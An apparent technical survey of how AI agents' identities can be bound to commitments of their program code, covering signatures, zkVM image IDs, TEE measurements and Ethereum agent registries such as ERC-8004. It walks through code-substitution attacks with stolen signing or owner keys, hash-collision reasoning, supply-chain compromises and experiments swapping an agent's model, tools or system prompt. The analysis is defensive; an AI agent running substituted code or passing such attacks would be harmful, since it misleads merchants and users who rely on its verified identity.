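# Binding an AI agent's identity to a commitment of its program code

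## What a signature proves about an agent, and what it does not

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions for somebody, such as reading messages, calling web services, placing orders and moving money. The parties it deals with need to be able to tell it from other agents and from impostors. Most designs give the agent a secret key for signing its messages and transactions, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures.

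To bind an agent's identity to its code, the agent's owner computes a program commitment, a short value that identifies one exact program, and records it in a public registry. Each action must then carry both a valid signature and evidence that the registered program produced it. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this approach, called BAID. It is meant to address a weakness of signatures, which is that anyone who gets hold of the key can run a different program under the agent's name.

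Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that only 21.9% of organizations treat their agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that a web service accepts much as it would a password. A service cannot tell agents apart by a key they share. Giving each agent its own signing key is an improvement, but how much of one depends on what a signature proves.

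### The parts of an agent

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a core, which is a language model, paired with a set of tools that the core may call. The core receives the transcript so far and returns text and a list of tool calls. The results go onto the end of the transcript, and the loop starts again. A tool can be anything from a web search to a payment service.

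Ordinary software, called orchestration code, runs this loop. It builds the prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply and runs the tools. Its configuration holds the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every model call), the list of permitted tools and the agent's credentials. In many agents now in use, the model runs on an outside company's servers, and little besides the orchestration code runs on the operator's side. Grigor and colleagues consider this code the main point of attack in such agents.

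The host is whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, which may be the operator or a cloud company. The verifier is the person, program or smart contract that decides whether to accept what the agent does.

Lin and colleagues illustrate their system with an agent that buys a laptop for a user. The agent finds a merchant's agent, and the two check each other's identity. The merchant's agent confirms that the laptop is in stock, the buyer's agent pays "within authorized limits", and the merchant ships. Suppose the limit is 2,000 dollars per order, and the orchestration code checks it just before every payment. A sales page may persuade the language model that a 2,600-dollar laptop is a bargain, but the check still blocks the order. Nothing outside the program enforces the limit, so the user's protection is only as good as the assurance that this program is the one doing the buying.

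### Hashes, signatures and smart contracts

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing the cap in the laptop agent's code from 2,000 to 20,000 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint for a file, because it is short enough to publish and anyone who has the file can easily recompute it.

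A digital signature scheme uses a pair of keys, a secret key $sk$ and a public key $pk$. The holder of $sk$ computes a signature $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(y)$ on a message $y$. Anyone can then run $\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(y, \sigma)$, which returns 1 if the signature matches the message and the public key, and 0 otherwise. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, public keys are 32 bytes long and signatures are 64. The signature covers the exact message, so if someone on the network alters the price in a signed order, verification returns 0.

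A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. When a transaction calls the contract, those computers each run the same code and must agree on the outcome, so no one computer can change the contract's records by itself. A contract can serve as a registry by storing a table of agents and their public keys. It can also hold money and act as a verifier, releasing the money only on a valid signature.

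The merchant's software looks up the laptop agent's public key and uses it to check the signature on each order. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) also makes the agent's identifier the SHA-256 hash of its public key, so that nobody can pick an identifier freely. The identifier is tied to the key but not to the program, so an operator can rewrite every line of the agent's code without changing the identifier.

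### The code substitution attack

Lin and colleagues describe what an attacker can do with a stolen signing key in three steps:

1. The attacker runs a malicious program $P'$ instead of the legitimate program $P$.
2. The attacker signs the output of $P'$ with the stolen key.
3. The attacker presents that output as the legitimate agent's.

For the laptop agent, $P'$ could be a copy of the original with the payment test deleted and a new delivery address. It produces an order $y'$ for 9,000 dollars' worth of laptops, and the thief computes $\sigma' = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(y')$. The merchant then finds

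$$\mathrm{Verify}_{pk}(y', \sigma') = 1.$$

The merchant's software worked correctly. The check takes only a public key, a message and a signature, so changing the program that produced the message cannot make it fail. The thief could even type the order by hand, sign it and get the same result.

The merchant learns that someone or something with access to $sk$ signed this exact order. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes the key as an agent's main trust anchor, holds that an attacker cannot forge a signature without the private key. A thief who steals the key can therefore sign orders that look as genuine as the agent's own. The owner can revoke the key and issue another, but only after noticing the theft. Lin and colleagues call this a gap between "who holds the key" and "what code is running".

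The gap does not depend on theft, as Nguyen and Husain's experiments show. They simulated a federation of organizations whose agents carry certificates and signatures, then altered the agents' models, tools and system prompts while their identities stayed valid. They tested five language models, with five variations of each attack and three repetitions of each variation. Without any check on the agent's setup, the system stopped none of the attempts to swap the model, 81% of the attempts to plant a poisoned tool, and 27% of the attempts to rewrite the system prompt, the last only because the model sometimes refused to comply. When Nguyen and Husain compared the model, tool and prompt with approved versions, all three figures rose to 100%. The results are good evidence that identity checks miss such changes, but weak evidence about how a distant verifier could detect them, because the comparison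 ran inside the same process as the simulation, with no signed report and no untrusted party in between.

Digital identity standards have the same gap. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, observes that decentralized identifiers, a web standard that ties a person or organization to a controlling key, do not specify what kind of computation acts under that key.

### A stolen credential in practice

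Attackers are already known to publish altered versions of ordinary software under a trusted name. Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, published an account of one such attack from December 2025. In November, a wave of malicious packages known as Sha1-Hulud had exposed the company's developer secrets, which gave an attacker the source code of its browser extension and the API key it uses to publish to the Chrome Web Store. The attacker took the code of an earlier version, added a routine that collected users' wallet data, and published the result as version 2.68 on 24 December. The release passed the store's review and went out automatically. It bypassed the company's own approval step because the API key allowed direct uploads.

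The attacker drained about 8.5 million dollars from 2,520 wallet addresses, according to the victim company, whose investigation was still going on. The company rated a link to Sha1-Hulud as only likely, though with high confidence.

The parallel with an agent is close, but the stolen secret was a publishing credential, not a signing key, and the victims ran the altered program on their own computers. The second difference, if anything, makes the agent's case worse. A suspicious user could take the extension apart and find the added code, whereas a merchant who receives an order from the laptop agent can inspect only the order.

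Attackers have since used the same method on software that AI agents depend on. In September 2026, someone with access to a maintainer's account released an altered package for connecting agents to tools, with valid records of its origin. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) quotes investigators who described every step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". A month later, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), attackers apparently used engineers' stolen GitHub tokens to release a malicious version of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway to language models.

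### The thief, the operator and the host

So far the attacker has mostly been an outsider with a copied key. Two other parties can substitute code, and it matters which of them a defence is meant to stop.

Someone who steals only an agent's signing key can send messages signed as the agent while the real agent keeps running and sending its own. Storing the key carefully helps prevent this. For example, a security chip can sign messages without releasing the key, but an intruder who can send requests to the chip can still get signatures from it.

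The operator holds the signing key legitimately. A company that runs the laptop agent for its customers could advertise the 2,000-dollar cap, then delete the test that enforces it because the company earns a commission on more expensive machines. The signatures would remain valid, and protecting the key better would not help, because nobody stole it. Grigor and colleagues cite reports that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and allegations that others manipulated an agent's output to advertise tokens or authorize salary payments. An operator also tends to hold the owner key, which controls the agent's registry entry, and so may be able to change the record that a verifier checks the agent against.

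The host can usually do whatever the thief can, because whoever controls a machine can read a key from its memory unless special hardware prevents it. The host can also falsify the program's inputs without touching the key or the program. If it reports the price of the 2,600-dollar laptop as 1,900 dollars, the genuine code runs, its test passes, and the agent signs an order it should have refused. Grigor and colleagues treat the host as their principal adversary and assume it may replace models, tamper with inputs, and fabricate, suppress, or selectively reveal outputs.

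In practice these roles overlap. For example, an operator who runs the agent on their own server is also the host. Lin and colleagues combine most of the roles into one adversary, who may hold stolen keys, control the network and the machine on which the agent runs, and forge replies from outside services. That is a demanding standard, but it makes their claims harder to interpret, because a defence can work against a key thief without stopping an operator who is free to register a new program or a host that feeds false prices to the correct program.

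### Programs as identities before AI agents

The idea of naming a program, and not just a key, as the source of a message is more than thirty years old. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) developed a theory of principals, the parties to which a system can attribute statements. They let a machine act in a role, which they noticed is much the same as running a certain program. The program's full text was far too long to serve as the role's name, so they used a hash of it. A file server could then grant access to "machine A as program P" but refuse machine A when it ran anything else. Since successive versions of a program have different hashes, a certificate could tie each approved hash to the program's name.

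The 1992 design already contains much of the modern proposal, but its evidence for the digest is the machine's own report. Lampson and colleagues say that anyone who trusts a machine to run a program must also trust it to report correctly which program it is running. They partly addressed this for the operating system by proposing that the machine's secret key be readable only at start-up and then hidden by the hardware, since otherwise one operating system could impersonate any other. The design still requires trust in the host throughout.

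*A Public-key based Information Management Model for Mobile Agents* (Rodríguez and Sobrado, October 2000) describes a simple attack on signed mobile agents, which are programs that travel from computer to computer with their code and data. A home server signs the agent's code and sends it out with a pointer to the public key that other hosts should use to check the signature. A hostile host changes the code, signs the new version with its own private key and redirects the pointer to the matching public key. The next hosts check the signature and find nothing wrong. To avoid detection, the hostile host only has to restore the original code before the agent gets home.

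This attack requires no stolen key, because the other hosts learn from the agent itself which key to check it against. Rodríguez and Sobrado knew of attempts to protect the code by scrambling it or by running it in encrypted form, and judged running encrypted code impractical at the time. In their own scheme, each host on the route signed its data together with checksums of the home server's public key and of that server's signature on the code, so that a later change to the code would not match the data the agent already carried. They admitted that a hostile host could still throw away all the data and start again with new code and a new key. Only the home server, once the agent came back, or a host that already had the right public key from another source could detect this.

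## What a program commitment covers

The merchant's software needs a reference for the right program so that it can reject an order from a substituted one. Lin and colleagues define a function that takes a program $P$ and returns its program commitment, $C_P = \mathrm{CommitProg}(P)$. They allow several constructions, the simplest of which is a hash of the compiled program. How much this hash helps the merchant depends on how much of the agent it covers.

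### From source code to a hash

Lin and colleagues built their prototype on RISC Zero, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is software that runs a program and outputs a proof that it ran correctly. RISC Zero's program commitment is the image ID, and computing it takes five steps:

1. The developer compiles the source code into an ELF file, a standard format for executable programs. The file must hold 32-bit code for RISC-V, a simple open processor design.
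2. A loader reads the parts of the file that belong in memory, puts each four-byte word at its address, and records where execution starts.
3. The loader does the same for the kernel, a small supervisor program that runs beneath the developer's code.
4. The software divides memory into pages of 1,024 bytes and hashes each page. It then hashes the page hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last value is its root.
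5. A SHA-256 hash of the root, together with a starting position of zero, gives the image ID.

The loader's code is in RISC Zero's *risc0_binfmt/elf.rs* (2025), and the tree's code is in RISC Zero's *risc0-binfmt 3.0.4* (2025). The tree covers four gigabytes of address space, or about four million pages, most of them usually empty. If the laptop agent's 2,000-dollar cap is stored in one page, raising it to 20,000 changes that page's hash and all 22 hashes above it, up to the root. Anyone with the file can recompute these hashes.

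RISC Zero's loader skips anything in the ELF file that never reaches memory, such as debugging information, so two files that differ only there have the same image ID. The project's own introduction is therefore a little imprecise when it describes the image ID as a special hash of the ELF file. The image ID also covers the kernel, which the agent's developer probably didn't write.

SP1, a competing zkVM from the company Succinct, uses the hash of a "program verification key". This key has no secret half and isn't used to sign anything. In *sp1-hypercube 6.2.4*, part of SP1's current source code, the key consists of the program's starting address, a digest that covers the initial memory, a commitment to tables that encode the instructions, and some configuration flags. The developer's tools compute it from the ELF file. According to Succinct's *Solidity SDK*, a smart contract that checks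 a proof takes the key's hash, the proof, and the program's public values as inputs. The same program source code has different commitments under RISC Zero and SP1.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. A TEE's program commitment is the measurement, a hash of the code loaded into the isolated area. Ron and Monperrus (2026) write in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* that the hardware's signed statement typically includes the measurements, the TEE's own identity and, optionally, the inputs and outputs of the computation. Code in a TEE runs at close to normal speed, so a measurement can cover much more software than an image ID, up to a whole operating system.

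### Finding two programs with one commitment

Lin and colleagues state that any modification to $P$ yields a different commitment. This can't be literally true, because there are far more possible programs than 256-bit strings, so some programs must share a hash. How much computation it takes to find such a pair depends on who is searching.

Someone who steals the laptop agent's signing key can pass off a malicious program $P'$ as the agent's own only if $\mathrm{CommitProg}(P') = C_P$, where $C_P$ is the commitment already in the registry. In a second-preimage attack, the thief keeps making trivial changes to $P'$, such as rewording an error message, and hashes each version until one matches. With an $n$-bit hash, each version matches with probability $2^{-n}$, so the thief should expect to try about $2^n$ versions, or $2^{256}$ for SHA-256.

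A dishonest operator who has not registered anything yet has more freedom, since any matching pair will do. The operator writes an honest agent and a crooked one, then generates $k$ trivial variants of each. That makes $k^2$ pairs, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of matching, so a match becomes likely at around

$$k^2 = 2^n, \quad\text{or}\quad k = 2^{n/2}.$$

In a collision attack, an operator generates variants of an honest program and a malicious one until one of each has the same hash. The operator could then register the honest program, let auditors approve it, and later run the malicious one, and the evidence would still match the registry. For a 256-bit hash, this takes about $2^{128}$ variants. That is far fewer than a thief would need to match an existing program's hash, but the attack is still infeasible because a machine computing $10^{21}$ hashes a second would need about ten billion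 years.

The zkVM commitments fall slightly short of these figures. RISC Zero's tree uses Poseidon2, a hash function that takes little computation to prove things about. Its output is eight numbers, each below a prime of about $2^{30.9}$, or roughly 247 bits in total, so finding a collision takes about $2^{124}$ work. The final SHA-256 step can't undo a collision in the tree. SP1 version 4 had the same limit, since *sp1-prover 4.1.2* hashes the key to eight numbers of the same size before packing them into 32 bytes.

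The program's hash is unlikely to be the weak point. L2BEAT, a site that tracks Ethereum projects, gives SP1's current proof system 98 bits of proven security. That is a guaranteed minimum, and real attacks may take much more computation, but going by the proven figures, forging a proof for the registered program would be easier than finding another program with the same hash.

### Why the hash needs a reproducible build

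A merchant who looks up the laptop agent finds a hash of 64 hexadecimal digits and can't learn anything about a spending cap from it. The operator can publish source code that includes the cap, but may have registered a program compiled from different code. To check, the merchant, or an auditor the merchant trusts, has to compile the published source and compare the hashes.

Compiling the same source code often produces different files, because a compiler may write file paths or timestamps into its output, and two versions of a compiler rarely produce identical code. A build is reproducible if independent parties can compile the same source and get the same file, byte for byte. Axiom's *Reproducible Build*, the documentation of a service that generates proofs for the zkVM OpenVM, states that secure use requires reproducible builds. Axiom compiles inside a container, a packaged copy of a software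 environment, with Rust 1.93.0 on the host side and a specific nightly version of the compiler for the proven program. Succinct's *Reproducible Builds* similarly instructs readers to build a program called SP1 Helios in a container with a fixed version tag, compute the verification key, and compare keys.

Ron and Monperrus consider reproducible builds brittle and hard to maintain, especially with complex toolchains. They instead run the compiler inside a zkVM, which produces a proof that a known compiler turned a given source into a given output, so nobody has to repeat the build. They compiled 200 randomly generated C programs, 31 source files from the cryptography library libsodium and 21 from OpenSSL, and all 252 proofs verified. Verification failed, as it should, when they swapped the compiler, altered the source, changed the output or reused an old proof.

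The approach works on a small scale. The test used ChibiCC, an educational compiler of about 10,000 lines, to compile single source files rather than whole applications. An agent written in Rust with a few hundred dependencies is far beyond that scale. The verifier also has to agree beforehand on the compiler's image ID, so somebody still has to establish where the compiler binary came from.

Operators don't always publish source code. L2BEAT lists 23 program hashes for SP1's current version and marks three "Code unknown", though it shows no project using two of those three. If an agent had a hash like that, a verifier could still notice a change of program, but no one could tell from the hash whether the program had a spending cap to begin with.

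A reader who has the source code can still miss a fault that lets someone else take control. Vulners' *risc0 vulnerable to arbitrary code execution in guest* describes one in RISC Zero's platform library. When the proven program asked the host for data, a crafted reply could write anywhere in the program's memory, and the host could use this to run its own code. The commitment would stay the same, because the hash fixes the program's memory at the start, including any bugs. Succinct also treats the program's security as outside its responsibility. Its *SP1 Security Update* calls it critical that the program being proved is secure, and LambdaClass' *The future of ZK is in RISC-V zkVMs* quotes the company as saying that a proof is "meaningless if the program is corrupt".

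### AgentID and the Agent Identity Document

A code hash alone can't identify an agent, if only because a thousand customers may run identical copies of the same software. BAID's identifier, the AgentID, therefore combines four things: a readable name, the program commitment $C_P$, a hash of the agent's profile, and the ID of the user to whom the agent belongs. The profile is a configuration file with the owner's biometric template, behavioral rules and security policies. Lin and colleagues give this example for a merchant's sales agent:

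| Part of the identifier | Example |
|---|---|
| Readable name | baid:agent:laptopretail:salesadvisor |
| Hash of the program | sha256:2c1d7fa9c5b84d6f9a1e3d |
| Hash of the profile | sha256:8af4c61bd0b9e2a7d17f |
| ID of the user | org:laptopretail:cn:sales-division |
| Version number | 1.0.0 |
| Resulting AgentID | agentid:5f04cf173a987be6a98e |

The signing key is not one of the fields, so replacing a stolen key does not have to change the identifier. Changing a spending cap would alter the program commitment if the cap is in the code, or the configuration hash if it is in the profile. The registry stores both hashes next to the AgentID, so a verifier can compare each one separately.

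The hashes in the example are too short. A SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal digits, and the AgentID here has 20, or 80 bits. Presumably Lin and colleagues shortened them to fit the page. If a registry stored only 80 bits, a dishonest registrant would need only about $2^{40}$ hashes to prepare two agents with the same identifier, which a single graphics card could compute in minutes.

The Agent Identity Document, from VET, the framework of Grigor and colleagues, starts from the agent's parts instead of its binary. It has one entry for the language model and one for each tool. Each entry describes the component and also specifies how to check evidence about it. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document:

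$$\mathrm{ID}_A = \mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{serialize}(\mathrm{AID})).$$

Serializing means writing the document out as one string of bytes. Everyone has to do this the same way, since even reordering a field would change the hash.

The sample document describes a trading agent that uses the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o at OpenAI's address. Two hashes fix the small functions that turn the agent's text into a web request and read the reply. The entry also contains the public key of a notary, an outside service that vouches for the exchange with OpenAI. The agent's one tool fetches cryptocurrency prices, and a committee of seven checks it. If the operator changes the model, adds a tool or picks a different notary, the agent gets a new identifier.

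This covers much more than BAID's AgentID, whose example has no field for a model, but it is less exact in places. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as specified, and the document contains the model's name, not a hash of its weights (the numbers that determine what the model does). If the company serving the model changed the weights and kept the name, the identifier would stay the same. The sample also has no field for a system prompt, so the hash covers the prompt only if the prompt is part of the function that builds the request.

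### What the hash leaves out

The model is the largest omission. When a model runs on another company's servers, the orchestration code contains only its name and a web address, so the model's behavior can change without changing the code's hash. In the discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a developer raised the problem that agents can behave very differently depending on the language model, yet the model is not part of an agent's signature. The developer noted that the same is true of A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. A proponent of the standard answered that whoever designs the validation should make it possible to check the model where it matters, and that reputation is enough otherwise.

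A validator can confirm which model answered, but the verifier still has to know which model to expect. If the operator can name the expected model afterwards, they can name whichever one they used. The committed record therefore has to include the expected model, as VET's document does. Nguyen and Husain's simulation suggests that this is worth the trouble, since every attempt to swap the model succeeded until they compared the model with an approved version.

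Prompts and settings raise a similar problem, but it can be fixed. A program inside a zkVM has no network, files or operating system, as Sigma Prime's *SP1 zkVM Security Guide* explains, so anything not compiled into it arrives from the host as untrusted input. A host could give the laptop agent a new system prompt without changing $C_P$. To prevent this, the program can hash the prompt it receives and compare the result with a registered value, as BAID does with the profile. The commitment doesn't cover code that the developer leaves on the host's side, such as a spending check.

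Whether a program commitment covers a library depends on when the library loads. RISC Zero's loader accepts only complete executables, so the hash covers any library the compiler built in. Many agents, however, are Python programs that load their packages as they start. If the operator measured only the main program, an agent's measurement would not have changed when it picked up the malicious LiteLLM release. SP1's verification key includes a flag for whether "untrusted programs" are enabled, which appears to mark programs that may run code placed in memory later. An auditor should check that flag before trusting the rest of the key.

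An extreme case is a commitment to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The Python interpreter has the same hash whether it runs the laptop agent or a script that empties a bank account, so the script needs its own hash. In the discussion of *ERC-8354*, a proposed Ethereum standard for confidential policy verdicts on agents, one participant agrees with a rule to "register the interpreter once" and keep the record of each run elsewhere. The rule is sound only if the record of the run also fixes the policy or script that the interpreter executed.

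The standard identifies a program by the hash of its bytecode, the compiled code that a smart contract stores on the blockchain. The same participant's program is a server that signs verdicts, so it has no bytecode on the chain to hash. The participant asks whether to hash the server's public key and policy version instead, or to deploy a small contract just to have some bytecode.

Committing to a hash of the public key or to the small contract's bytecode would not help much against code substitution. A hash of the public key identifies whoever holds the secret key, which brings back the original weakness, and the contract's bytecode would describe the contract, not the server. The server's program is a file like any other, so its owner could easily hash it. But the blockchain's computers all run a smart contract's published code, while a server's hash is only the operator's claim about what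 the server runs until a proof of execution or an attestation backs it up.

### Exact programs or certified properties

Operators complain that hashes cover too much. Updating a library, the compiler or RISC Zero's kernel can change the image ID even if the program's logic stays the same. *Native proof verification*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, treats this as an open problem for rollups, which are systems that process transactions away from the main Ethereum chain and post proofs to it. A rollup that has fixed the old hash in its contract stops working until somebody changes the contract. The problem would probably be worse for agents, because their developers update them often.

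A reply from SP1's side disputes part of this. According to the reply, a program compiled for one major version of SP1 by convention keeps its hash and works with every release of that version, apart from some security patches. This convention covers updates to the proof system, but an operator who recompiles the agent with a newer library will still usually get a new hash.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), the security researchers Sadeghi and Stüble proposed attesting that a program has a given property instead of attesting its exact hash. They argued that a verifier seldom cares which exact program is running, only whether it has the property. Attesting exact hashes also reveals the machine's configuration and lets a service refuse anyone whose software comes from a competitor. In the laptop case, the property might be "never pays more than 2,000 dollars per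 order". Any version of the agent that kept the cap would pass, so the operator could fix a spelling mistake without involving the merchant.

The difficulty is establishing that a program has the required property, such as a spending cap. One proposed answer is to have a trusted party examine programs and certify the ones that qualify. The merchant then relies on the certifier's judgment and secret key, and a thief who stole that key could certify a program with no cap. Exact hashes have a different problem, which is that they reject harmless updates. That seems the better way for a payment agent to fail, because it is annoying but doesn't cause the buyer a large loss. Certifying a cap is fairly easy, since an auditor can read the few lines that enforce it, but whether an agent "buys what the user would have wanted" depends on the model, and nobody knows how to certify that.

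In practice the two approaches can be combined, because a certificate has to refer to an exact program and a hash is the natural way to identify one. The rollup proposal uses a similar arrangement, with a stable identifier on the chain and a proof that links it to the current version's hash. The exact mechanism is still undecided. For agents, a simple version would be a registry entry listing approved program commitments, and anyone able to add to that list could approve a malicious program.

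## The on-chain record and who can change it

An operator that posts a program commitment on its own website could show one hash to an auditor and another to a merchant, or replace the hash without leaving a trace. A registry on a blockchain makes both much harder. The computers that maintain the chain agree on its contents, so two merchants who look up an agent in the same block find the same hash. Each change is a transaction in a numbered block, so in a dispute over an order from March, the merchant can show which hash the registry held at the time. Other contracts can also read the registry, so a contract that holds the buyer's money can look up the commitment and check a proof against it before paying, which it couldn't do with a hash on a web page.

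The chain's computers confirm only that someone with the right key wrote a certain hash, which may belong to a malicious program. The protection therefore depends on who can write to the entry.

### BAID's contracts

Lin and colleagues give each user and each agent a separate contract. The User Identity Contract holds the user's ID, a list of the user's agents, and the public key that matches the user's secret owner key. The Agent Identity Contract holds the address of the user's contract, the agent's status (running, stopped or deregistered), a link to a file of further details, and a group of attributes that includes $C_P$, the configuration hash and the AgentID. Users send their transactions through a third contract, the Entrypoint, which checks them and can let a user pay an agent's transaction fees.

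Before registering an agent, the user has to pass an identity check. A zero-knowledge proof shows the contract that an approved institution has verified the user, without revealing the user's name. Three functions then manage the agent's entry:

- `addAgent` creates the agent's contract and puts its AgentID on the user's list.
- `updateAgent` changes the agent's attributes after checking that the caller is the owner, and records the time and version.
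- `removeAgent` sets the status to deregistered and takes the AgentID off the list, but keeps the old records for auditors.

Ethereum charges for transactions in gas, a unit of computation and storage. In Lin and colleagues' tests, registering a user took 390,325 gas and registering an agent 507,763, while an update took 128,837 and deregistration 124,117. Registration uses more gas because it creates a contract and fills new storage slots, which takes 20,000 gas per slot, while changing a slot already in use takes 5,000. At a billionth of an ether per unit of gas and 3,000 dollars per ether, registering an agent would cost about 1.50 dollars and updating it about 39 cents.

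The AgentID depends on $C_P$, so updating the program should change the AgentID, but the user's list already contains the old one. Lin and colleagues don't explain whether `updateAgent` replaces the AgentID everywhere or leaves it as it was. A careful merchant would recompute the AgentID from the fields in the entry and compare it with the AgentID from earlier orders.

### ERC-8004 has no field for code

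Most registered agents use *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. The standard defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation, each deployed once per chain.

The first draft of *ERC-8004*, from August 2025, recorded only a number, a web domain and a blockchain address for each agent, and only that address could change the entry. In the deployed version, each agent is a token of the kind used for digital collectibles, and whoever holds the token owns the entry. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's number and reviews go with it, so the buyer could put different software behind an agent with a good reputation.

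The token links to a registration file that contains the agent's name, description, image, service addresses, registrations on other chains and, optionally, the kinds of evidence it supports. The link may lead to IPFS, a storage network where a file's address depends on its contents, so changing the file requires a new link, which leaves a record on the chain. If the link is an ordinary web address instead, whoever runs the server can edit the file at any time without leaving a record on the chain.

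Neither the file nor the token has a required field for a program commitment. Owners can attach extra metadata under any label, so the laptop agent's operator could store $C_P$ there. But the standard reserves no label for it, so other people's software would have no standard way to find it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should tie together its operator, its service address, its model or software version and the authority of its wallet, among other things, but an agent can fully comply with *ERC-8004* without giving a software version.

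One metadata label, `agentWallet`, does have special rules. It holds the address that the agent signs with and receives payments at. Quicknode (2026), a company that provides access to blockchains, describes confusion between this address and the token's owner as a common source of "trust bugs". The documentation of the *ERC-8004* contracts, in a copy adapted for the Filecoin network, gives three rules for it:

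1. At registration, the contract sets the wallet to the owner's address.
2. To change it, the owner must supply a signature from the new wallet.
3. When the token changes hands, the contract clears the wallet, and the new owner has to set it again.

### The Validation Registry

The Validation Registry is the part of *ERC-8004* closest to a check on code. The agent's owner, or someone the owner has approved, sends a request that names a validator and contains a hash of the data to check, such as the inputs and outputs of a job. Only the named validator can respond. In an earlier revision of the text on Ethereum's standards site, the response is a number from 0 to 100, and the validator can respond to the same request more than once.

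A validator could be a contract that checks a proof of execution against $C_P$ and responds with 100 if the proof passes. The merchant would then see on the chain that the registered program had produced the order. But the agent's side chooses the validator, so a thief with the owner key could name a contract that always responds with 100. The merchant therefore needs a list of trusted validators and must know what a response of 100 means for each one.

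For now, the Validation Registry offers little to rely on. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on any main network by 13 May 2026. Quicknode lists addresses for it on test networks, but according to the contracts' documentation, this part of the standard is still changing in discussion with developers who work on trusted execution environments. In June the official contracts repository was still adding only the other two registries, for identity and reputation. 0G Labs (2026), which runs its own blockchain, reports that the repository accepted its contracts for both on 11 June. The standard was still a draft in July.

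### Registrations and working agents

By 13 May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had counted 32,343 registered agents on Ethereum, 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain and 50,985 on Base, more than 170,000 in total. Only 3%, 4% and 15% of them, respectively, or about 12,000 agents, had both a valid registration file and at least one live service address. These addresses are described as live in the study's summary but as "declared" in its introduction, so the share that would respond to a message may be smaller.

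On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, 83% had a valid file, but hardly any of those files led to a service. Xiong and colleagues conclude that most registrations are placeholders, and many owners created them in batches.

The top 1% of wallets hold 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% of those on Base, partly because platforms register agents for other people. Someone who stole the owner key of a large wallet could take over many agents' entries at once.

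### What two newer drafts would add

*ERC-8273* (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2025) proposes approving actions individually because nobody can guarantee that the same agent stays behind an *ERC-8004* account. An attestor, a party that the receiving contract trusts, examines the agent and the proposed action off the chain. It then makes a single call to a registry, which opens an authorization and carries out the action through the agent's wallet. The authorization disappears when the transaction ends, so nobody can reuse it.

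An authorization names a general capability, such as making trades, and may also contain a hash of one exact action. In one example, an attestor approves a swap of at most 1,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar. If someone raises the amount to 100,000, the receiving contract computes a different hash, finds no matching authorization and refuses the swap. An attestor for the laptop agent could ask for a proof of execution before every payment and approve only that payment.

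The proposal lets the attestor record a hash of its evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof or a hardware report. The registry stores this hash without checking the evidence, and the draft does not specify which attestors to trust. The attestor also needs a reference for the correct program. If it takes $C_P$ from an entry that the owner key can change, someone who steals that key can still get a malicious program approved.

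The other draft, *ERC-8274*, is about checking proofs of AI inference, which are evidence about how a model produced an output. Participants in its discussion contrast its verification registry with ERC-8263, a separate draft that lets an agent record a hash of its evidence on the chain. One participant describes a working example in which a verifier looks up the agent's wallet in *ERC-8004*, checks the wallet's signature on a record of the run, and confirms that the hash of the input is on the chain.

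This dates the input and shows which key signed the record, but does not show which program ran. The lookup returns the agent's current wallet, so after a key change, a genuine earlier record fails the check unless the verifier looks up the wallet as of the older block.

### Replacing the commitment with the owner key

Suppose a thief has the owner key of the laptop agent in BAID. The attack takes three steps:

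1. The thief writes a program $P'$ with no spending cap and computes its commitment $C_{P'}$.
2. The thief calls `updateAgent` and replaces $C_P$ with $C_{P'}$.
3. The thief runs $P'$ to produce an order $y'$, and generates a proof $\pi'$ that it did so.

The merchant looks up the agent, finds $C_{P'}$ and checks the proof against it, together with the program's public inputs $x$ and a verification key $vk$ for the proof system:

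$$\mathrm{Verify}(vk, C_{P'}, x, y', \pi') = 1.$$

The proof is genuine, since $P'$ produced the order. Finding another program that matches the original commitment is infeasible, but replacing the commitment takes one transaction.

BAID's other checks depend on the same key. To verify the operator, the system compares a camera image with the face template in the agent's profile. The thief can put their own face in a new profile and register its hash. The credentials that set out what an agent may do are signed with the owner's private key, so the thief can also sign a new one with a higher limit.

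Lin and colleagues include this theft in their threat model, where the adversary may obtain the private keys of "legitimate users or agents". But their argument that BAID prevents code substitution even after a key theft covers only a stolen agent key, and elsewhere they rely on an "immutable blockchain registry". The registry's history is immutable, but `updateAgent` can change the current entry. Their claim therefore holds only while the owner key is safe. A dishonest operator can also change the entry without stealing a key.

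Storing $C_P$ in an *ERC-8004* entry would be riskier by default, because the contract initially sets the agent's wallet to the owner's address. Unless the operator changes this, the agent signs its daily messages with the owner key, which then has to be available to the agent's machine. Anyone who steals the key from that machine can also replace the commitment. The rule that a new wallet must sign its own appointment does not stop the thief, who can create a wallet and sign with it. The thief can also transfer the token to another account, and the rightful owner can then no longer correct the entry.

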